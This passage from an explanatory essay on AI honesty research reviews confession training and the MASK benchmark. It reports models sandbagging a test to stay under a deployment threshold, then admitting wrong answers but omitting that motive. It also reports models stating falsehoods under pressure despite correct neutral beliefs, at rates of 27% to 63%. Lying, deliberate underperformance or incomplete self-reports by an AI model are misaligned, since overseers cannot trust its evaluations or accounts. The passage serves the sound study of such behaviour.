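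The argument depends on the model having noticed the fault. A model that gave a wrong birthday in good faith can't point to its error the way a model that cheated can point to the line of code. The grader doesn't have the right answers either, so checking a report that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original answer. A model could therefore earn a high reward for a sincere but mistaken report, and perhaps for a dishonest one.

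OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues add that the model was more likely to miss faults caused by confusion than intentional ones. If they are right, the method separates the two explanations fairly well, because a model with less reason to hide its faults admits most of those it has noticed, and the faults it does not admit show where its self-assessment fails. However, successful concealment might look like confusion to someone reading the transcripts.

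Their results on sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, are harder to classify. The prompt included a warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model's confessions on this test seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases. Confusion explains leaving out a motive less naturally than it explains overlooking a mistake, though the model may not have treated the motive as something it had to report.

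They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, but when it had, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. So the original model had often expressed some doubt when asked, which suggests that training partly turned existing doubt into clear admissions.

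Confessions provide less evidence about factual knowledge than the low rate of misses suggests. The 4.4% average combines hallucination with cheating and other faults that a model can notice more easily. The model also confesses after answering, so it may use information that was not available when it chose to answer. Barak and colleagues raise the question of whether a model confesses more accurately about its own replies than about another model's. That comparison would help show whether the model uses internal information to confess or only rereads the text.

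### Statements under pressure and neutral beliefs

To tell a lie from a mistake, an experimenter has to know what the model would say without a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides about 1,500 test cases for this purpose. Each pairs a prompt that pressures the model to state something false with neutral questions about the same fact. Suppose a model consistently gives the US poverty rate in 2020 as 11.4% when asked neutrally, but writes 8% in a press release for a politician. MASK counts the 8% as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answers. If the model had believed the figure was 8%, the press release would be inaccurate but honest.

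The researchers ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the model lacks the knowledge or contradicts itself, they record that it has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. They do not count evasive replies as lies either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the prompts as applying six kinds of pressure, including asking the model to defend a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics or continue a misleading draft.

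Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45%. Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

These results show that a model can make a false statement despite holding a correct belief, but not why it does so. Many of the prompts ask for misleading text, so the model may be following instructions with no aim of its own. The researchers wrote the intent to mislead into the situations and did not test whether the model had it. Their automatic scoring also disagreed with human labels in about 14% of a sample of 150 cases.

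MASK provides little evidence about whether models know their limits, because it excludes questions on which a model has no stable belief. A model that invents a different birthday for the little-known chemist each time it is asked would not count as lying. An experimenter could adapt the method by comparing reports of confidence instead of statements of fact. A model might report 30% confidence in the date when asked neutrally, and 95% when the prompt gave it a reason to sound confident. If rewording the neutral question changed its reported confidence much less, the difference would be evidence that the model was misreporting its own limits.
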